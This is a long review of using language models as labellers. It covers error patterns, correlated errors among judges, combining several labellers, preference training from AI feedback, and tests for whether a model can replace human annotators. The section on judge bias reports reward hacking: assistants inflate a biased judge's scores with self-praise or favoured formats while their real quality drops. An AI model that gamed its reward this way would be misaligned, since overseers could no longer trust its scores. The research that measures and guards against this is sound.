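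However, a model's pattern of errors can change with the prompt. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) sorted errors in finding names into missed names, false names, names of the wrong type and names with the wrong boundaries. On a medical dataset with two types of name, the models mostly missed names. On news, different prompts produced quite different mixtures of errors, and the best sets of labels usually had the most even mixture. At least some systematic errors therefore come from the prompt, and rewriting it may remove them.

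### A different meaning of "systematic"

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, seem to offer direct evidence on a recent model, but they define "systematic" and "random" differently from Fang and colleagues. They call an error systematic if it comes from ambiguity in the task, so that people would make it too, and random if it comes from the particular labeller. A model that always confuses the same two categories is making a systematic error by Fang and colleagues' definition, but Xu and colleagues would count it as random if people didn't share the confusion.

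They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 on four tasks in education, such as rating the grammar of sentences by language learners. Two graduate students labelled a small sample of the same texts. If people are wrong on a share h of texts and the model on a share m, the formula attributes

m × h / (h + m)

to the task and the rest of m to the model. Xu and colleagues apply it separately to labels that are one step away from the right one on the scale and to labels that are further off.

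GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks, and the part attributed to the task changed by less than one percentage point. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that better models reduce their own errors but not those caused by ambiguity. But the formula itself makes such a result likely. If people are wrong on 10% of texts and a model's error rate falls from 40% to 30%, the part attributed to the task falls only from 8% to 7.5%, so almost all of the improvement is attributed to the model.

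The formula also uses only overall error rates, so it can't account for whether people and the model were wrong on the same texts. If both are wrong on 20% of texts, it attributes half of the model's errors to the task, even if the two sets of mistakes don't overlap. The study is a useful reminder that some disagreement with gold labels is unavoidable, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5's mistakes would cancel out in a student model's training data.

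### Voting among several models

If each model has its own quirks, a vote among several might remove them. Suppose three labellers are each wrong on 20% of texts in a yes-or-no task. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The error rate falls from 20% to 10.4%. If the three always make the same mistakes, it stays at 20%.

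Language models' errors are partly random and partly systematic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

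A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. The three models were therefore worth about 1.4 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 93.3% of pairs, barely better than one model alone.

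*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on three language tasks. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models worth 2.2 independent votes. At this correlation, an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

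| Task | Vote among nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another, first dataset | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, second dataset | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which of two explanations is more plausible | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Giving more weight to the more accurate models, or using the Dawid-Skene method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and the vote expected if the models' errors were independent.

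The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because Kohli used the gold labels to identify the best model. A project without gold labels wouldn't know which model to choose, and the best model differed between the first two datasets. People also disagree on many of the items, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

Faulty gold labels can also make strong models' errors look more alike than they are. Suppose 3% of the gold labels are wrong and the models give the right answer in those cases. Those cases then make up a tenth of the apparent errors for a model that scores 70%, but more than a third for a model that scores 92%. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the reference labels hardly changed the correlation. But that test used ten sets of judgments from small models, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

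A more varied panel of models makes more independent errors but is not necessarily more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six strong models with five weak ones. The panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right on only 91.5% of pairs, fewer than the three strongest models got right by themselves.

### MoLLIA's combiner

Systematic errors have one advantage over random ones: a program that has seen some right answers can learn to correct them. *Next Generation Active Learning*, by Qi, Yang and colleagues, applies this idea to active learning in a system called MoLLIA. Its labels come from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5-Coder and Yi 1.5. A small program, the combiner, turns their answers into a single label:

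1. The system asks each model about the same text several times. It records the probability the model gives to each label and how often the model chooses it. With four possible labels, this produces 40 numbers per text.
2. The combiner, a set of decision trees, learns from 50 gold examples how to predict the right label from these numbers.
3. It labels further texts from the pool, and those on which it is at least 90% confident become extra training examples for the combiner.

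These are the accuracies of the resulting labels:

| Source of labels | News topics | Film reviews | Question types | Medical abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five models | 80.3% | 92.6% | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Best single model | 83.5% | 95.0% | 76.8% | 73.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.5% | 94.2% | 73.2% | 68.0% |
| Combiner | 88.9% | 95.4% | 80.4% | 77.7% |

On all four datasets, voting beat the average model but did worse than the best one. The best model was Gemma on news and medical abstracts and Yi on the other two, so no single model chosen in advance would have been best on every dataset. The combiner beat the best model on all four, though by only 0.4 points on film reviews.

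The likely reason is that a vote gives every answer equal weight. If one model labels most questions about objects as requests for a description, those labels still count in full. The combiner can learn to give that model's "description" label little weight, or even to treat it as evidence for another label.

Qi and colleagues exaggerate when they describe MoLLIA as free of human labelling. They used 50 gold examples and also checked the combiner against each dataset's validation set, which has between 452 and 29,672 labelled texts. A project with only 50 gold labels might do less well.

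MoLLIA then takes two precautions when it trains the student. If the combiner's label for a new text differs from what the student predicted before training on it, the label gets only half the usual weight. The system also rules out any label to which all five models give a probability below 0.1%. The student's loss on each text is

W × (ordinary loss) − λ Σ log(1 − P(k | x))

where W is 1 or 0.5, the sum runs over the ruled-out labels k, and λ rises from 0.4 to 1 during the loop. A student that gives a ruled-out label a probability of 0.3 incurs a penalty of 0.36 before weighting, and at a probability of 0.01 the penalty is only 0.01.

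Ruling out labels works because the models are much better at excluding wrong answers than at finding the right one. Even on medical abstracts, the worst case, only about 1.2% of the ruled-out labels were correct. Ruling out labels improved the students more than reducing weights did. Reducing weights stops working against a systematic error once a student has learned it, because the student's predictions then match later labels that repeat the error, and those labels get full weight.

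With both precautions, the students performed about as well as those trained on human labels, and slightly better on film reviews. But the five labellers were small, and one strong model might do as well as all of them with the combiner. In Zhang and Takada's study, GPT-4o, without any gold labels, scored 88.7% on news articles with four topics, almost the same as the combiner's 88.9%.

### Replacing doubtful labels

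Lu and Smith tested two ways to find the labels that most need a human check. Entropy filtering ranks Qwen's labels by how uncertain the model was and replaces the most uncertain with gold labels. They tried replacing 5% and 25%. Their other method, which they call a consistency ensemble, asks Qwen about each text several times with different worked examples in the prompt. If the answer changes, a human label replaces it. Despite its name, this method doesn't settle labels by a vote. The students' accuracies with the 7-billion-parameter labeller were:

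| Training labels | Film reviews | Products | Manifestos | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 93.8% | 96.3% | 83.6% | 91.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 93.0% | 92.7% | 71.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen 7B, uncertain labels replaced | 93.3% | 91.8% | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Qwen 7B, inconsistent labels replaced | 93.5% | 95.1% | 81.6% | 89.2% |

Entropy filtering failed to improve the students, which did slightly worse than before on three datasets even though the replacement labels were correct. These drops are small enough to be chance, but there was clearly no large gain. Qwen must have assigned fairly high probability to many of its damaging mistakes. GPT-3.5 similarly reported fairly high confidence in many of its mistakes when Rouzegar and Makrehchi asked it for a confidence percentage.

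Repeated prompting recovered between 57% and 84% of the lost accuracy. Lu and Smith's figures show that it also made training more stable on manifestos, where the share of unchanged answers rose from 30% to 82%, the same as with gold labels, although they say that neither method improves stability. They don't report how many labels people had to replace. If Qwen's answers changed on a third of the texts, much of the gain may have come from having people label that third. A fair test would have people relabel the same number of texts chosen at random.

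Repeated prompting can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, so it suits a small, erratic labeller better than a strong one whose remaining errors are consistent. Asking a different model may not help much either, because strong models are often wrong on the same examples.

Ye and colleagues try to correct the labels without using human ones. Their method, SiDyP, flags training examples as suspect if the student represents them differently from others with the same label. The labels of the most similar trusted examples become candidates, and a second network learns to choose between them. On the nine relationships, this raised the student's accuracy from 51.6% to 64.3% with Llama 3 70B's labels and from 58.6% to 66.9% with GPT-4o's. On news posts with 20 topics, the gain was only 1.5 points.

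These gains suggest that many of the models' errors were surrounded by correctly labelled neighbours, so they were not wholly systematic. But the method can't correct an error when the neighbours are wrong too. If a model marks nearly every comment about border policy as hostile, the comments most similar to a mislabelled one will mostly be marked hostile as well, and the error will remain.

Correcting that kind of error requires labels from a source other than the models, and enough of them to include the affected texts. MoLLIA's 50 gold examples were enough to learn how five models tend to label common classes, but a random sample of that size would probably miss a topic as rare as border control was in the TikTok study.

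## What training on AI preference labels shows

Companies that build chatbots have trained them on a language model's labels since at least 2022, sometimes over several rounds. Their experience helps fill a gap, because most studies of class labels used a labeller that never changed. In the companies' training, though, the language model acts as a judge that picks the better of two answers to the same question, rather than sorting a text into a category. Researchers call training on these choices AI feedback.

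### From a choice to a trained assistant

Many developers use preference labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. Under the usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, the probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the judge should pick A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. The assistant then writes new answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

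Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs themselves. Suppose training has multiplied the probability of the preferred answer by u and that of the rejected answer by v. The loss on the pair is then

log(1 + (v/u)^β)

where β sets how strongly the loss responds to these changes. Before training, u and v are both 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63.

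Preference labelling is a lot like labelling with two classes, and the judge can still make random or systematic errors. The main difference is that an assistant writes the answers that the judge compares, whereas the student in an ordinary active learning loop can't change the comments in the pool. The assistant can therefore learn to write the kind of answer the judge picks.

### Constitutional AI

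Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, divided the labelling by subject. People labelled 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, and a language model labelled 182,831 for harmlessness. The method, developed at Anthropic, works as follows:

1. An assistant trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It criticises and revises its answers according to written principles, and a second model trains on the revised versions.
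2. The second model writes two answers to each provocative prompt.
3. A judge reads both answers along with one of 16 principles, drawn at random. Its probabilities for "A" and "B" become the label.
4. A reward model learns from these labels and the human ones together, and its scores train the final assistant.

Crowd workers found this assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities. The comparison was a little unfair to the assistant trained on human labels, though. The workers who supplied those labels had often rewarded evasive answers, so the assistant became evasive. The workers who compared the finished assistants were newly instructed to prefer an explanation to an evasion if both were harmless. Changing the goal makes old human labels outdated, whereas a judge can relabel everything under new principles.

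The judge's probabilities worked much better as labels than plain yes-or-no choices. When the judge reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and Bai and colleagues got the best results by restricting them to between 40% and 60%. With too much training, some assistants became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to provocative prompts.

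### AI labels against human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a more direct comparison. They took pairs of answers that people had already labelled, had Google's PaLM 2 Large label them again, and trained a small assistant on each set of labels. Human evaluators then judged the results:

| Task and measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts, preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
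| Helpful dialogue, preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue, answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The differences on the first two tasks were too small to rule out chance, and evaluators who compared the two assistants directly had no clear preference. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Training on both kinds of label did no better than training on human labels alone.

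The assistants did this well even though the judge's labels often differed from people's. With the best prompts, the judge matched the human choice on 78% of the summaries, 69% of the helpful dialogues and 72% of the harmless ones. People agree with each other on 73% to 77% of such summaries, but this comparison favours the judge because the researchers tested it only on summaries for which the human labeller had a strong preference.

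Even labels from a much weaker model, PaLM 2 Extra Small, were useful. They matched people's on only 62.7% of the summaries, but evaluators preferred the assistant trained on them to the starting model 68% of the time. Many of the labelling mistakes probably cancelled out. Better labels still seem to help. In a separate test of two assistants, the one trained on labels that agreed more with people's was clearly better.

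Another possible explanation for gains from AI feedback is that an assistant is simply learning from a stronger model than before. Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that developers often use a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, to write the answers for the assistant's initial training, and a stronger one, such as GPT-4, as the judge. In their experiments, training directly on GPT-4's answers worked better than existing methods that used AI feedback.

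This objection can't explain all of Lee and colleagues' results. In one experiment on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting assistant were the same model, and the judge scored each new answer directly during training. Evaluators preferred the trained assistant to the starting one 66% of the time.

### New answers for a fixed judge

Preference labels can go out of date during training. If an assistant learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, its own answers gradually become less like those in the pairs, and the labels become less informative about the mistakes it now makes.

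Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, therefore collected new labels at every step. The current assistant wrote two answers, PaLM 2 Large chose the better one, and the assistant trained on that choice. The judge stayed the same throughout. Human evaluators compared the result with an assistant trained by DPO on a fixed set of human labels:

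| Task | New AI labels better | Tie | Old human labels better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpful dialogue | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmless dialogue | 60% | 36% | 4% |

On summaries, the assistant trained on fixed labels began to get worse after about 3,500 steps, while the one trained on new labels kept improving. But the two sets of labels differed in both age and source, so the experiment doesn't show that AI labels are better than human ones collected at the same time. That comparison would be hard to run at full scale, because Guo and colleagues needed about 256,000 samples before the assistant's behaviour visibly changed.

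The size of the judge mattered more here than it had for Lee and colleagues. With PaLM 2 Large as the judge, Google's Gemini Pro rated the assistant trained on new labels above the one trained on old human labels 82% of the time. That fell to 36% with PaLM 2 Extra Small as the judge, so its new labels were worse than the old human ones.

### A judge that learns from its own choices

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the same model to write answers and to judge them, so each round of training changed how it did both. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each of several thousand new prompts and gave each answer three scores out of five. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answer with the highest average score for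 each prompt over the one with the lowest.

| Round | Preferred to GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Answer length (first round = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.42 |
| 3 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.34 |

(GPT-4 decided which answers were better for the second column.)

The model became slightly better at judging, although it received no new human examples after the first round. It ranked the same answers in every round, so the comparison is a valid test for harmful feedback. But people had written those answers, so the test doesn't show whether the model also became better at judging its own answers, which were more than twice as long by the third round.

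Three rounds are too few to tell how long the improvement would last, and Yuan and colleagues expect it to level off. They also saw little or no improvement on mathematics and logical reasoning.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) reports that when a model uses the same parameters to answer and to judge, training amplifies its poor judgments. RLTHF is a system that sends some comparisons to people. A version without any human labels barely improved over five rounds, with accuracy rising from 75.0% to 75.7% on dialogues and from 74.7% to 75.2% on summaries.

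### How answers grow longer

A judge with even a slight preference for long answers can make an assistant wordier. Suppose an assistant writes two equally good answers in each round, one 10% longer than its average and one 10% shorter, and the judge picks the longer one 60% of the time. The chosen answers average 0.6 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.02 times the assistant's average length. If the assistant's next answers match that length, answer length grows by 2% per round. Answers are 22% longer after ten rounds and 2.7 times as long after 50. If the judge chose at random, its choices would reflect quality no better, but the average length would stay the same.

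Answers lengthened much faster in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, by 42% in the second round and 64% in the third. Some of the added length may have been useful. When the researchers themselves compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, the later models won more often against a baseline. But people may also prefer long answers, and in Lee and colleagues' study, training on human labels made answers longer too.

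Guo and colleagues grouped summaries by length to check whether length explained the result. Within each group, human evaluators still gave higher scores to the assistant trained on new AI labels, so length was not the only reason for its success.

They could also control the length of the answers through the judge's instructions. When the judge looked only for helpfulness, the assistant's answers averaged about 120 tokens (words or parts of words). The average fell to 90 when the instructions asked for "helpful and short" answers and to 40 for "helpful and very short" ones. Quality also fell, from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72 and 3.26, though it stayed above the starting model's 3.19. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes another approach that corrects for length directly and also trains the model to judge its own judgments.

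### Judge bias in 2026

Formatting now seems to be a bigger problem than length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. On 30 of these pairs, four judges chose Markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, was much closer to neutral.

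Lee and colleagues had to show each pair to the judge in both orders because the order affected the choice, especially with small models. Order made almost no difference for the five models in *Judging the Judges*. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) still lists order and length among the known biases and describes judges' errors as predictable and structured, that is, systematic.

Training doesn't exploit every bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately gave a judge, Qwen3.5-27B, a preference for certain words, a certain format, a certain tone or self-praise. The judge scored answers against a list of criteria, and an unbiased version of it tracked their real quality. In six of eight experiments, the biased score kept rising while the unbiased one fell or levelled off. The exceptions were the preferences for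 tone and format, each on one of the two datasets. With the preference for self-praise, benchmark scores dropped from 33.3 to 23.7 on one dataset and from 47.4 to 36.1 on the other.

Self-praise can be a problem even when nobody has deliberately planted it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict what a computer system will return after a command. The model can raise its score by adding praise for its own prediction. As a safeguard, part of the score comes from a fixed program that checks whether the prediction is correct and is unaffected by praise.

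Many answers can't be checked this way, so developers have to go back to human labels. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new human labels slows the growth of these problems, but each further round helps less.

### Sending the doubtful comparisons to people

Since human labels are expensive, RLTHF tries to find the comparisons on which the judge was probably wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, who are not the group that compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 on education tasks, describe the following loop:

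1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the labels.
2. For each pair, the program subtracts the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the preferred one. A large positive difference means that the label fits the general pattern.
3. The program reverses the labels with the most negative differences. People label the pairs just above these, where the reward model is less sure that the label is wrong.
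4. A new reward model trains on the pairs with large positive differences and on the human labels, with each human label repeated four times. The loop then returns to step 2.

Without the repetition and the removal of doubtful pairs, five rounds of human labels raised accuracy by only about one percentage point on each dataset, compared with 9 to 13 points for the full method.

People labelled only 6% of the dialogues and 7% of the summaries, or roughly 10,000 and 6,500 pairs. The final reward models then labelled the whole dataset, and an assistant trained on those labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each assistant's answers to those of the starting model:

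| Source of preference labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The real saving is probably smaller than these figures, because some of the "human" labels had been changed to match a model. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed the 25% of dialogue labels and 20% of summary labels that conflicted with it. They treated the resulting labels as correct throughout. Preparing the 6% or 7% therefore required all the human labels, and the reversals removed many of the disagreements that are hard for a reward model to learn. A new project would have to work with unaltered human labels.

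Like FreeAL's filter, RLTHF can miss consistent mistakes, such as a preference for longer answers, because the reward model learns them too. People check a few of the pairs with large positive differences, mainly to find out whether GPT-4o has badly misunderstood the task, but the checked pairs make up less than 0.1% of the dataset.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) instead uses human labels to improve the judges. Like LLMaAA, it adds similar human-labelled examples to each prompt. Several language models then label each pair, and a program combines their labels. This might correct a shared preference for long answers if the examples include good short ones.

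### Choosing which answers to compare

Selection can also reduce the number of comparisons that need labels. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt. A reward model predicted the quality of each answer and how uncertain that prediction was. A selection rule then chose two answers for a language model to judge. After each batch, the reward model trained on all the labels so far.

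The researchers then used the finished datasets to train an assistant by DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Answers compared | Assistant, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two that both look good (DTS) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
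| A small model's and a large one's, with no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Selecting pairs of answers by uncertainty produced a worse assistant than selecting them at random, and made no clear difference to the reward model. Selecting pairs whose answers probably differed a great deal in quality worked far better, and 5,000 to 10,000 of these comparisons trained a better assistant than 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that the labels are less noisy when one answer is clearly better.

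The method in the last row of the table needed no labels, because the large model's answer was always treated as the better one. The resulting data worked well for DPO but gave poor results with two other training methods and for the reward model.

The best difference in quality within a pair may depend on the task. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend moderate differences for training a reward model, whereas in the table the largest differences worked best. The labelling budget can matter too. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), one way of choosing pairs worked best with few human labels and another with an almost unlimited supply.

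### What applies to class labels

The steady growth in answer length should not occur in ordinary active learning, because a student model that sorts comments can learn a labeller's bias but can't rewrite the comments to suit it. The risk returns if the loop also uses a language model to write new training examples and keeps the ones the labeller rates highly.

Unlike preference labels, class labels also don't go out of date as the student learns. A comment that was hostile in the first round is still hostile in the tenth. A project can therefore collect all its class labels at the start, as Hakimi and colleagues did, without losing the benefit that Guo and colleagues got from new preference labels.

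Self-improvement probably doesn't carry over to classification either. Guo and colleagues note that choosing the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one, so a model can learn something from judging its own answers. In classification, the labeller and the student do the same task. When Xiao and colleagues retrained a student on its own labels, its accuracy hardly changed.

The rule of comparing very different answers also works poorly for choosing examples to train a classifier. An assistant can learn what to write from a good answer paired with a bad one, but a classifier learns little about the boundary between hostile and non-hostile comments from one that is obviously hostile.

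Soft labels, which give the student the labeller's probabilities instead of its single best answer, are worth trying in classification. In the TikTok study, students trained on yes-or-no model labels were often very confident when they were wrong. Soft labels might reduce this overconfidence if the labeller is less confident in the labels it gets wrong.

Lee and colleagues' finding that AI labels can match human ones applies mainly to tasks where reasonable people disagree about the answer. They make no such claim for medicine, law or employment, where they recommend that trained experts set the standard.

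## How to test whether a language model can replace a human labeller

Before a project hands any labelling over to a language model, it can compare the model's labels with several people's labels for the same examples, usually about 100. Many studies report only one number, such as kappa or accuracy against the majority vote, which can make the model look better or worse than it is.

### What average agreement leaves out

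An average can hide rare classes, such as the missed diagnoses that GPT-5 mini mostly overlooked despite its high agreement with physicians.

The score a model needs also depends on how well people agree with each other. Krause and Chang's threshold of 0.8 kappa makes little sense for a task where experts reach only 0.6 with each other. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual people also disagree with the majority vote, so a model's score is hard to interpret without knowing what a person would score.

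Higher agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee correct conclusions. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o label three kinds of text. It agreed with people best on news headlines about global warming, with a kappa of 0.57. Yet according to the human labels, headlines containing words such as "expert" and "proven" were less likely than others to treat global warming as a serious concern, while GPT-4o's labels led to the opposite conclusion.

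Finally, agreement with human labels poorly predicts how well the student model will perform. Ye and colleagues found that the pattern of the labelling errors matters as well as their number.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace the fixed threshold with a comparison between the model and individual people. At least three people label the same examples, and the model labels them too. The test then runs as follows:

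1. Leave out one person. For each example, work out what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the person left out.
2. Let M be the proportion of examples on which the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and H the proportion on which the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from H, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled labellers such as students, and 0.2 for experts.
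4. Check with a paired t-test whether M is higher than H − ε by more than chance would explain. The statistic is t = (H − M − ε) / (s/√n), where n is the number of examples and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the person's result and the model's on each example.
5. Repeat with each person left out, then correct for having run several tests. The correction, called Benjamini-Yekutieli, keeps the expected share of false wins below 5%.
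6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of people the model beats. The model passes if it beats at least half.

Leaving the person out matters because their own vote would otherwise help to decide the answer they are judged against.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara are crowd workers who each mark the same 100 comments as hostile or not. They all agree on 72. Of the other 28, Anna is outvoted on 4, Ben on 10 and Clara on 14. A language model then labels the same comments. Its label differs from theirs on 7 of the 72 unanimous comments. It matches the majority on 3 of the 4 comments where Anna was outvoted, 8 of the 10 where Ben was and 11 of the 14 where Clara was.

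With Anna left out, the model is closer to Ben and Clara on 3 comments, and Anna is closer on the 7 where the model contradicted everyone. They tie on the other 90, so M is 0.93 and H is 0.97. With s at 0.315, t is (0.97 − 0.93 − 0.1) / 0.0315 = −1.90. The p-value, which is the chance of a result this favourable if the model really fell short by the full allowance, is 0.030.

| Person left out | Model closer | Person closer | Tie | M | H | p-value |
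|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 7 | 90 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.030 |
| Ben | 8 | 7 | 85 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.003 |
| Clara | 11 | 7 | 82 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.0007 |

Without a correction for running three tests, the model would beat all three labellers. The correction lowers the limit for the largest p-value from 0.05 to 0.027, so the model no longer beats Anna. It still beats Ben and Clara, so its winning rate is two thirds and it passes. But if the allowance ε were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the model would beat none of the three.

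### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with plain instructions and no worked examples. Two of the models could not read images.

| Task | Labelled by | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How two words are related | Crowd | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support in chatbot answers | Experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations | Experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
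| Framing of climate articles | Skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Opinions on aspects of a restaurant | Crowd | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries | Experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | Skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | Crowd | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | Skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | Crowd | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

At least one model passed the test on eight of the ten datasets, but only 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset passed. With four worked examples in the prompt, two models also passed the test for summaries. Asking models to reason step by step often made results worse.

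A model can pass a test on a whole dataset but fail on part of it, so testing each question separately is safer. On skin lesions, for example, the models did well on questions about colour but badly on questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical.

The basic test can also pass a poor labeller when one answer dominates. People gave 89% of the summaries the top mark for consistency. Mistral 7B, a small model whose marks were similarly skewed, passed on consistency, although its marks across the summary dataset barely correlated with people's. A model that gave every summary the top mark would have passed too. To correct for this, Calderon and colleagues weight each example by the inverse of its majority label's frequency, so that a class with 2% of the examples counts as much as one with 89%. This version is the better choice for labelling rare classes.

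ε is harder to choose. The models Calderon and colleagues examined almost always failed the test when ε was below 0.05 and almost always passed when it was above 0.3. The suggested values are most lenient where experts do the labelling, because experts cost the most. Mistakes may also do the most harm there, so a hospital could reasonably choose a smaller value. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that the researcher can justify.

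Trying many prompts makes a pass more likely. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to 103 criteria for grading students' answers in economics and medicine. At least one combination of model and prompt passed on 90 of the criteria, but only 42% of the 5,787 attempts passed. With about 56 attempts per criterion, a few probably passed by luck, so the winning prompt should be tested again on new examples.

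### Testing the agreement of the whole group

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, test whether a model can take a person's place in a group of labellers without changing how well the group agrees. They replace each person in turn with the model and measure agreement, using Krippendorff's alpha, before and after each replacement on many random resamples of the examples (bootstrapping). The model passes if the average change in alpha is reliably smaller than a margin, which they base on the difference in alpha between two groups of people.

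GPT-4o mini passed the equivalence test on film ratings (p = 0.004) but failed it on judging the truth of politicians' statements (p = 0.155). The failure means only that the test didn't establish equivalence. It doesn't show that the model judged the statements differently from people, as agreement (alpha) was 0.098 for people alone and 0.100 with the model.

The fact-checking data could hardly have settled the question. The human labellers agreed with each other little more than chance would predict, and each replacement changed only one of the 43. Even random labels lowered alpha only to 0.090. The p-values are also questionable, because the formula counts each resample as a new observation. Drawing more resamples can therefore lower the p-value without any new labels, and it tended to do so on the film ratings.

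An equivalence test has another drawback if you only want good labels: a model can fail by making the group agree more. Omar and colleagues, who include all three creators of the alternative annotator test, therefore test only whether the model lowers agreement. Their program draws three human labels per example, replaces one with the model's and recalculates alpha, repeating this many times. The model passes if disagreement, meaning 1 minus alpha, rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the repetitions. If people have an alpha of 0.6, alpha with the model must stay above 0.56.

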